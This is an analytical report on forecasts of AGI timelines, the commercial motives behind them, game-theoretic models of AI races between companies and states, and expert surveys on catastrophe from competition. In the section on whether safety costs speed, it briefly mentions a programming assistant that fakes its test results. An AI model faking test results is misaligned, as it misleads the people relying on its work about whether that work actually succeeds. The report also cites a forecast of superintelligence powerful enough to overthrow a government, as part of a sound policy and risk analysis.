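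Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and later headed AI safety at a US government institute, has one of the shortest timelines. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that he sees a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their methods until they can protect them from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own systems going wrong.

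The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, had argued for a year and a half that current models are less useful than they look because they can't learn on the job. He still thinks so, but in Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he defends his new view that superintelligence will arrive by 2030. A reader who used AI at work every day objected that they saw no sign of this, and Patel agreed that models like GPT-6 can't yet automate all white-collar work.

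Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, has also shortened his timeline. He writes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that "monumentally transformative things may well happen within months rather than years" (Häggström, 2026).

These changes of mind are not independent. Christiano's interview influenced Häggström, and much of the wider shift followed the same report on a single company. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the shift but thinks many people were only catching up with what they should have noticed months earlier. He also warns that forecasters are predicting different events. Christiano's one-in-three estimate concerns a system's power to overthrow a government, while others forecast automated AI research, visible effects on the physical world, or the point after which people can no longer change course.

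### Sceptics of a fast transformation

Few prominent sceptics now expect AI to stop improving. Ege Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, and in early 2026 Epoch AI used him as its example of someone who publicly argued that AGI was decades away. By November his median for full automation was 2040, 14 years off. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, had expected a fierce argument between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, but they agreed on a good deal:

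| | Erdil | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligence explosion that makes AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% | Over 50% |
| Expected in 2027 | AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed | Superintelligence |

Both men thought the difference between 20% and 50% mattered little for policy, because even 20% is high enough to require a plan. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty might be necessary.

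In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but argue that its effects will arrive at the much slower pace at which people and organisations change. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system, for example, still has to rearrange its staff, records and legal responsibilities. They take seriously the idea that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence follows. They point to a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks.

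Altman's admission in August supports them, especially since he would benefit from faster adoption. The lack of large effects on growth or employment so far also supports them. Revenue is the best evidence on the other side, because companies don't usually pay for tools that nobody uses. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, whereas superforecasters had expected $90 billion by December. Still, $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's output.

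If the three are right, AGI could arrive in 2028 and have much less effect that year than company heads suggest. A lead of a few months would also help a government less, because its army and industry would need years to adopt the technology. This argument is weakest against Christiano's scenario, in which the AI acts without waiting for anyone to adopt it.

### The survey of AI safety leaders

In February 2026 organisers surveyed people at the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers published. Half of the respondents put the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving between about 2032 and 2037. Half put the year by which it had a 25% chance between about 2028 and 2032.

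Critics objected that these narrow bands understate how much experts disagree. Half of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave medians between about 2045 and some date after 2120. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195.

The comparison with Kokotajlo is misleading, because his 168 years describe one man's uncertainty, while the five-year band describes the spread of many people's medians. The comparison with AI Impacts is fairer. Part of the difference may come from the question, since the summit survey used a 90% threshold and AI Impacts asked about all tasks or occupations. Most of it probably comes from the respondents, since people who attend a summit on threats to humanity's existence are likely to think powerful AI is fairly near. The survey is a reasonable guide to what AI safety leaders believed that winter, but not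 to how much experts in general disagree.

### The forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to forecast AI developments that year. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 people. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would be extremely bad for humanity. The respondents were far from a representative sample, which makes their accuracy interesting.

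| Test | What it measures | Best score when the survey ran | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Faults in real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple office tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
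| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |

The forecasters came within a percentage point of the FrontierMath result, which is impressive because about a third of them answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, when the record was only 2%. Their forecasts were least accurate on hacking. Epoch AI suggests that some forecasters ignored the existing trend, and that others expected companies to hide high scores for fear of scrutiny.

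The forecasters were less accurate about revenue and public opinion. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains some of the error, but the companies' revenue also grew nearly fivefold in a year when many respondents expected it to double or triple. The forecasters overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, predicting 2% when only about 0.6% did.

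The forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating to "high" for the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did. Epoch AI counts this as an underestimate, although events with a 30% chance should happen fairly often. The written explanations are better evidence of a mistake, because many forecasters wrote that they didn't expect AI to give beginners meaningful help.

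### Todd's comparison of four groups

Todd compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, company heads and himself for the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. Experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Company heads were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that when they said something would happen in six months, it took six to eighteen.

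The superforecasters' mistakes began before the period he compared. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached that standard in July 2025, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page from the If Anyone Builds It campaign. The campaign opposes building superintelligence, so it has an interest in choosing the most embarrassing example.

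Todd gives two reasons for his errors, which may also explain other people's. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, but the fast trend continued. He also misread how scores rise. When a test is new, a score may double from 2% to 4%, a gain of only two points. The same amount of progress later takes it from 10% to 20%, but someone expecting another two-point gain would have predicted 12%.

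The groups' forecasts can't be compared directly. Superforecasters and panellists gave numbers in answer to fixed questions, while company heads made loose predictions in interviews, so somebody has to decide which remarks to score and what they meant. In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By that autumn he considered this true inside Anthropic, but it was not true of the software industry as a whole. The prediction was wrong if it referred to the whole industry, though a generous scorer would count it as right for the companies that mattered most.

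Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict AI's success in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". With so many public predictions about AI, somebody was bound to be right about mathematics, so Schmidt's success is weak evidence of how well company heads forecast in general.

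### From test scores to dates for AGI

The AI Digest's forecasters were about right on the tests for 2025, and their median forecast for HLMI was 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says this "naively" suggests that HLMI is on track for 2030.

The word "naively" matters because forecasters who expected HLMI after 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it sooner, and even slightly better, though the difference could be chance. People with short timelines did tend to predict higher AI test scores. But others, such as Erdil, can expect the same test scores and still think AGI is far away, because they doubt that the tests measure the abilities AI still lacks.

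The results of a year like 2025 are weak evidence for either short or long timelines if both views predicted similar scores. Suppose we consider the two views equally likely at first, and the results had a 60% chance of turning out roughly as they did on the short view and a 50% chance on the long view. These percentages are invented. After seeing the results, we should raise our probability for the short view from 50% to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%. Stronger evidence would come from an event that is much more likely on one view than on the other, such as companies replacing most of their office staff.

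Staff of the AI Futures Project, who have some of the shortest timelines, did well. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. The AI Futures Project reports that they did best on questions including public concern, which rose less than most people expected, and worst on tests for which they predicted too much progress. Their colleague Eli Lifland, who chose the scoring method, kept his rank anonymous.

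The record is much more damaging to the slowest forecasters. The AI Digest's typical respondent was right about FrontierMath in 2025, while most of the LEAP panel expected an even lower score a year later. Anyone who expected AGI in 2080 mainly because tests like this would take decades no longer has that reason, but the results barely weaken a 2080 forecast based on how slowly robots and institutions change.

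### Commercial motive

Company heads gain when people believe that AGI is near. Investors pay for future profits, customers don't want to fall behind, and talented researchers want to do historic work. Siegler thinks "AGI" is now a marketing term and sees no downside for OpenAI in using it as one. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, Anthropic was due to go public on 19 November, two weeks after METR's report on the company.

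This motive is a good reason to discount what these people say, but we can't tell from it by how much. Todd's rough rule, based on the record of claims about the next few months, is to allow up to three times as long as predicted. Applying it to Hassabis's two to three years gives a range from late 2028 to late 2035, still well before LEAP's 2050. But the error could easily grow for forecasts that cover several years. No company head has a record of forecasting AGI correctly, because AGI hasn't clearly arrived under any of their definitions.

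Some of what they say also runs against their interests. Altman asked for limits on his own industry, and Amodei called on it to slow down. A cynic could reply that warning about a product's enormous power also advertises it, and that large companies can handle regulation more easily than small ones. Many people with no financial stake in the companies, including Häggström, have reached similar conclusions, but they rely heavily on information the companies chose to release. Christiano joined OpenAI's board shortly before his interview, although he spoke as a private citizen and asked for a pause that would cost the company money.

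The discount should probably be larger for claims about the economy than for claims about test scores. Altman expected GPT-4 to overturn the software industry quickly. He was wrong by years instead of months, and in the direction one would expect from someone with a commercial motive.

Governments hear these statements too. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) described how talk of superintelligence had spread from Silicon Valley to the British prime minister and the American president soon after they met company heads. Forecasts that help American companies sell shares may also convince Chinese officials that their country is about to lose a race.

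## The model in Racing to the Precipice, and its successors

Whether the fear of losing a race makes a catastrophe more likely depends on how a government or company responds to that fear. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, addresses this question with a small mathematical model. A journal version appeared in 2016, and most later models of AI races build on this model or respond to it. It contains no data about the United States, China or any real AI system, so its percentages aren't forecasts, but we can use it to see which conditions make racing dangerous.

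### The rules

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a *capability*, or how good it is at building AI, and chooses a *safety level* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI then works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster, equally bad for every team.

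A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its *enmity*. At enmity 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is 1 in Katzke and Futerman's example, where Washington considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control of a superintelligence. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

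Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that enmity depends on how much the technology would change the balance of power, as well as on how hostile the rivals are. Even bitter rivals have little reason to skip precautions to get a slightly better fighter jet first.

The model puts capability and safety on the same scale, so we can compare a lead with the delay that precautions cause. If complete safety would delay a project by ten months, a lead of 0.2 would let the leader spend two months on precautions and still tie with a rival that took none.

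### Two teams with nothing to hide

Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.7 and the follower 0.5, and both know this. Call the lead Δ (here 0.2), enmity *e*, and the leader's safety level *s*. The follower can let the leader win, which it values at (1 − *e*) × *s*. Or it can cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ and win. It would then succeed with a probability of almost *s* − Δ, and it values its own success at 1. Undercutting pays if

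*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ ÷ *e*.

The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as its lead divided by enmity, Δ ÷ *e*, without provoking the follower. Less safety would only add to its own risk, so it chooses Δ ÷ *e* or 1, whichever is smaller.

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

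At enmity 1, the leader can take only the precautions that fit within its two-month lead. At enmity 0.5, it can be twice as safe, because the follower would rather see its rival succeed than take a larger risk itself.

The teams could reach this point by small steps. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and both begin with complete safety. The follower cuts its safety to just under 0.8, which would put it ahead, and the leader cuts a little to get back in front. They keep going until the leader is at 0.4 and the follower at 0.2. If the follower cut any further, it would overtake the leader but have slightly less than a 20% chance of success. That is no better for the follower than letting the leader win, which gives a 40% chance of a success that the follower values half as much. The teams have reached a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither can do better by changing only its own choice. The leader wins,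 but it takes a 60% risk of disaster to keep the follower from overtaking it.

### More enmity, more teams, more information

To compare races in general, Armstrong and colleagues let chance set each team's capability, anywhere between 0 and a maximum called µ (mu). When µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race and a team gains little by skipping precautions. They then solve the model for *n* teams under three assumptions about what the teams know:

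| What each team knows | Safety level (never above 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | µ ÷ (*e* × *n*) |
| Only its own capability, *x* | *x* ÷ (*e* × *n* − *e* + 1) |
| Everybody's capability | Winner's lead ÷ *e* |

Armstrong and colleagues thought the case where a team does not know its own capability was close to the real situation in 2013. Organisations knew what money and staff they had, but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work.

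Their formulas give these chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have:

| µ | Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everybody knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

More enmity never lowers the risk, because the more a team hates losing, the bigger the gamble it will take to win. When enmity is 0, every team chooses complete safety, so competition creates danger only if the teams care who wins.

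Extra teams usually add danger too. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, extra teams make a close second place more likely. The average gap between the top two is a third of µ with two teams and a sixth with five. But when each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and the winner of a five-team race is seldom weak. In that case, if capability matters enough, as in the last two rows, five teams are slightly safer than two.

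Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know whether it is weak has no special reason to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know, but they later acknowledge that their formulas don't always support this. In the first row, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when all capabilities are public. A weak team that knows only its own capability gambles even if its rival is just as far from success or too far ahead to catch. Once capabilities are public, the leader takes risks only if the second team is close.

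### Luck and open information

In the original model the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu and colleagues give the lower-scoring state a chance. If one state's score is higher by some gap, its probability of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × gap)),

where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. With a gap of 0.2, the better state wins 50% of the time when *m* is 0, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the rule of lead divided by enmity returns.

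Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small advantage does more to determine the winner. A state has little reason to skip precautions if doing so barely improves its chance of winning, but it has a strong temptation to skip them if the slightest advantage guarantees victory. Decisiveness also determines whether public information about capabilities makes the race safer. States that learn they are far apart relax, while those that learn they are nearly level hurry. In the main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information until decisiveness reaches about 6. Above that, the danger when states learn they are close outweighs the benefit when they learn they are far apart.

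Two episodes from the late 1950s illustrate these effects. Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Honest disclosure might have slowed that race. But when the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, the Americans sped up their own satellite programme. Both cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations. The missile build-up is also better evidence of how fear affects a country's weapons purchases than of how it affects its safety precautions.

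Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states probably believe it is highly decisive if they expect fast, predictable progress, and they warn that unfounded hype could add to the danger. Even a mistaken forecast of superintelligence in 2027 could therefore increase the risk if officials took it to mean that the better-funded project was sure to win.

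They also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If both sides run dangerous experiments during the race, the risk is higher. The loser tends to be less careful, and each side's own caution protects it less when the other can still cause a disaster.

### When a bigger lead is more dangerous

Under the original rule, a bigger lead never hurts, but it can in the race described in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022). The race lasts many rounds, and both sides gain knowledge at random over time. In each round, a side can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A side that waits long enough will master the technology completely and can then deploy it safely, unless its rival has ended the race first.

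A simplified example shows why a side that is behind might not wait. In it, the leader is certain to win if the laggard waits, but the laggard has a crude system it could deploy. That system has a 29% chance of winning the race, an 11% chance of causing a disaster and a 60% chance of achieving nothing. If the laggard values victory at 0, disaster at −1 and losing at −*e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the leader, then waiting is worth −*e* and deploying is worth −0.11 − 0.6*e*. Deploying is better if enmity is above 0.275. If the system had only a 9% chance of winning, with the same chance of disaster, enmity would have to be above 0.55.

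A gap is therefore more dangerous than a tie when enmity is high and the laggard has usable technology, because a laggard that caught up could get the same performance from a version it understood better. When enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard holds back, and a gap is safer than a tie. A lead large enough to make the laggard give up is safer still. This matters to those who argue for an American lead over China, because a one-year lead might reassure Washington without being large enough to make Beijing stop trying.

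Stafford and colleagues prefer reducing enmity, which doesn't increase the risk in any version of their model. They don't recommend that other countries help whichever power is behind. Where the model has several possible outcomes, they report the one with the lowest risk, so real rivals could face a higher risk.

### Safety research that backfires

Making a technology safer, or sharing safety knowledge with a rival, can increase the overall risk if it persuades both sides to deploy something they would otherwise have left alone. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with enmity at 0.3, both sides can avoid the most powerful version when each attempt to use it carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster. Below about 17%, both always use it. Research that lowered the danger from 21% to 16% would therefore make the whole race more dangerous, although research that nearly eliminated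 the danger would make the race safer.

Sharing a partial improvement is most likely to backfire when the rivals are only moderately hostile and fear of an accident keeps them from deploying dangerous systems. The problem is smaller between bitter enemies, who are willing to deploy such systems anyway.

Faster safety research has a more reliable benefit in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). They describe two companies that can develop AI at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at its own steady pace. There is no danger as long as neither company's capabilities get ahead of what safety research can support. Faster safety research lets the companies develop AI faster without risk, so they gain less by racing. These companies can avoid danger completely by staying within the safe limit, whereas the improvements in Stafford and colleagues' example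 only make each attempt less dangerous.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer, because both sides are better off keeping it. But when the rewards of being first are high, whether the pact can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

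### Short races and long ones

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask which habits would spread among many developers who copy whoever does well. Developers compete in pairs and share the prize if they finish together. A developer that ignores safety works *s* times as fast as a careful one, but faces a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its gains.

In a short race, the final prize matters far more than anything earned along the way. If all developers ignore safety, they reach the prize *s* times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Developers as a group are therefore better off being careful when *s* × (1 − *p*) is less than 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

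Copying favours carelessness up to a higher value of *p*. A careless developer wins the whole prize against a careful one and half against another careless one, for a total of 1.5 prizes. A careful developer wins nothing against a careless one and half against another careful one, for a total of 0.5. Because of this threefold advantage, caution spreads only when 3*s* × (1 − *p*) is less than 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

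| Speed without precautions | Carelessness pays for the group | Caution is better, but carelessness spreads | Caution spreads by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | *p* below 9% | 9% to 70% | Above 70% |
| 1.5 times | *p* below 33% | 33% to 78% | Above 78% |
| 3 times | *p* below 67% | 67% to 89% | Above 89% |

Han and colleagues conclude that regulating a short race helps only in the middle range. In a long race, where developers earn mostly from each step, caution spreads more easily and can exceed what is best for the group.

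Their reasoning suits a failed product better than a catastrophe, because they measure welfare by what the developers earn. They also consider setbacks that spread to other developers, but a disaster could kill people who never took part in the race. A government that allowed a 30% risk because the developers would come out ahead on average would be ignoring nearly everybody affected.

### Races that the teams can stop

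The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* can't call off the race, and each makes only one choice about safety. Several models from 2026 let rivals slow down or stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. A disaster would permanently end both companies' profits, so each has a selfish reason to avoid one.

If the danger from racing is low enough, both companies race. If it is high enough, racing can't last as an equilibrium and both can settle into matching the pace of safety research, which the paper calls pacing. In between, either outcome can sustain itself. With the values that Fudenberg and Koh use in their examples, the boundaries are:

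| Speed of safety research, relative to the fastest AI development | Pacing can't last | Either can last | Racing can't last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Hazard below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Above 1 |
| 90% | Hazard below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Above 0.2 |

The hazard is a rate in the model's own units of time, so we can't translate these numbers into a real chance of disaster. The middle column shows the kind of trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. A company that slows down alone gives up its lead and gets only a brief period of safety if its rival keeps going. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with a similar structure, adapted from Han and colleagues' model. If players are limited to the two simplest strategies, always safe and always unsafe, both are equilibria when the maximum risk is between about 52% and 92%.

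Openness matters because each rival needs to know whether the other has kept its word. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them. If a company hides its progress for six months while safety research advances at half its top speed, the company gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed development before anyone can respond. In the middle range, pacing can therefore last only if the delay before rivals can respond is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, as METR did at Anthropic, could shorten that delay.

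Faster detection doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which a company that stops can never restart. If each company is fairly sure that the other is rational, both might stop at once. But better monitoring can tempt each to wait until it sees the other stop, which keeps both racing for longer. Once detection is fast enough, stopping becomes self-enforcing again. If the companies trust each other too little, every equilibrium in this model ends in disaster.

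Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow for a disaster much worse than losing the race. If the disaster is bad enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If it is less bad, both may race, especially when they are nearly level, or they may face the same trust dilemma as the two companies. In a fourth case, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive, much as luck does in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

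Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They base this figure partly on the AI Impacts surveys and Müller and Bostrom's poll, so it has the weaknesses of both. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence until it is safe. The paper is still useful because it shows that a state could pause out of self-interest. But this result depends on how bad officials *believe* a disaster would be.

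### Does safety always cost speed?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every increase in safety slows a team at the same rate, and the later models keep some form of this trade-off. None of them measures it. Roussel and colleagues call safety a tax on capability, but some safety work makes a product better. A programming assistant that fakes its test results is less safe and less useful, so a company has a commercial reason to fix it even during a race. Stafford and colleagues accept that the safest weapon design may sometimes also be the most effective, and claim only that the trade-off is common enough to study.

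Suppose instead that each team in the two-team example could reach a safety level of 0.5 without losing any time, and that only precautions beyond that would slow it down. The leader could then use its lead of 0.2 for further precautions and reach a safety level of 0.7. Even a follower that spent no time on safety could only tie with it. At enmity 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 30%.

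The largest number in the original example depends as much on the degree to which safety work slows a team down as on rivalry. This doesn't mean that half the danger from real AI would disappear without regulation. Companies will fix frequent failures because customers notice them. But searching at length for a rare, catastrophic failure, or delaying a launch because nobody can explain a strange test result, takes time and may never impress a customer. The trade-off between safety and speed probably remains strongest for the precautions that matter most for preventing a catastrophe.

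### One winner, one disaster, one player

In the original model, the first team to finish gets everything. If advanced AI spreads gradually instead, enmity is lower and the race should be safer. But a race doesn't need a single winner. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, there is no finishing line and both companies earn money throughout, yet they still race when the danger is low enough.

A disaster might also hurt the state that causes it more than anyone else. Stafford and colleagues find that their main results still hold in this case, although a state would no longer have a reason to deploy early just to stop its rival from causing a shared disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies fear the same disaster less than democracies do, and calculate that a democracy would take fewer precautions against an autocratic rival than against another democracy. They base the assumption on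 evidence that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war, which may not apply to AI accidents.

The assumption that each country is one player fits the AI race worst. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, treats the United States and China as the two main players in a series of strategic interactions. But the leading American company has to worry about domestic rivals as well as China.

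Armstrong and colleagues give every pair of teams the same enmity, but as a rough extension we can divide the lead by the enmity separately for each rival. Suppose an American company leads a Chinese project by 0.2, with enmity 1, and leads another American company by 0.05. Competition with the Chinese project limits the leader's safety level to 0.2. If the enmity between the two American companies is only 0.1, competition between them limits it to 0.5, so China is the tighter constraint. But if that enmity is 0.5, the domestic limit is 0.1, and a larger lead over China would make no difference.

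*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competition between companies. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety, and the more companies there are, the larger the share each puts into speed. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dropping out wouldn't protect a company from a catastrophe that another company caused, so it may as well try to win.

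The same critical number determines whether extra resources help. More computing power per company always brings AGI sooner. With few companies it also makes AGI safer, because they can do more safety work while also moving faster, but with many companies it makes AGI more dangerous. Limiting chips could therefore backfire in an industry with only two or three leading developers. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the model also supports a cautious government-backed AI project, because private competitors may respond by becoming more careful. But the paper treats the companies as one industry, and a government project that American companies found reassuring might look to the Chinese government like the start of a military race.

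## Surveys that asked experts about competition between states

The race models explain why rivals might cut corners, but they don't include a real estimate of how likely that is to end in disaster. The closest thing to one is a survey by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, who asked 272 specialists in AI risk to rate 24 kinds of harm, including harm from competition. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the panel estimated a 16.6% chance that competition would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took new measures.

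Foreign-policy experts answered questions about AI and war in two other surveys. Nobody in any of the three surveys estimated how much the danger would fall if the United States and China stopped competing. That comparison is needed to support the claim that their rivalry makes bad outcomes more likely.

### Three rounds of answers

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and read each other's reasons anonymously between rounds. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to the most famous panelist. Reading the reasons also helps experts who misunderstood a question correct their answers.

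The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. In the second and third, panellists saw the distribution of everyone's ratings and the written reasons, and could change their own ratings. The researchers pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave them unchanged. 214 people finished all three rounds.

Panellists needed two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory or a government AI agency, or at least three substantial pieces of research on AI governance and risk. The researchers invited people from a database they had compiled, asked them to nominate colleagues, and let others apply through a public form. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through a colleague, 163 took part. Panellists came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America, so at most about a fifth could have been from China.

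Each person rated the severity of only those risks they considered themselves expert in, and between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. People who consider themselves expert in competition probably think it matters.

### What counted as a catastrophe

Panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The top three levels included these thresholds:

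| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial (3) | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe (4) | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic (5) | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

An event only had to meet the threshold in one column, so a cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe. A loss of $50 billion fits no level on the scale, because the researchers raised the top threshold from $10 billion after a trial of the questionnaire showed that AI-related risks already cause more damage than that each year. The scale also covered harm to rights, privacy and democracy, and Saeri and colleagues admit that the different kinds of catastrophe aren't equally bad. They think a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one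 million.

The LEAP panel's median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. The Delphi panel's figure, which covers competition alone, is 16.6%, more than fifty times as high. Much of the difference probably comes from how the panels defined a catastrophe. LEAP's threshold was far higher, the death of a tenth of humanity, and its experts' answers also implied about a 31% chance of a much smaller disaster by 2035.

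The two studies also summarise their answers differently. Saeri and colleagues report the mean, which a few very high answers can raise substantially. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 about human extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI, the mean was 16.2% and the median 5%. If the Delphi answers were equally skewed, the median answer would have given competition about a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues say their panellists disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were.

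### The panel's rating of competition

The category was called "competitive dynamics". It shared the highest mean severity with two other risks:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures (95% interval) | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
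| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5% to 10% |

A risk can have the same mean severity as another and a lower chance of catastrophe, because the mean includes every level. Here are two invented sets of answers:

| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Mean severity |
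|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 5% | 13% | 28% | 37% | 17% | 3.48 |
| Risk B | 7% | 12% | 29% | 30% | 22% | 3.48 |

As with competitive dynamics, more of Risk A's danger lies just below the top level. Competition ties for first on average harm but ranks fourth of the five on catastrophe. Even the catastrophe ranking is uncertain, since the intervals overlap heavily. The intervals show roughly how much the average might have changed if the researchers had recruited different people of the same sort, but they don't measure whether the panel is right.

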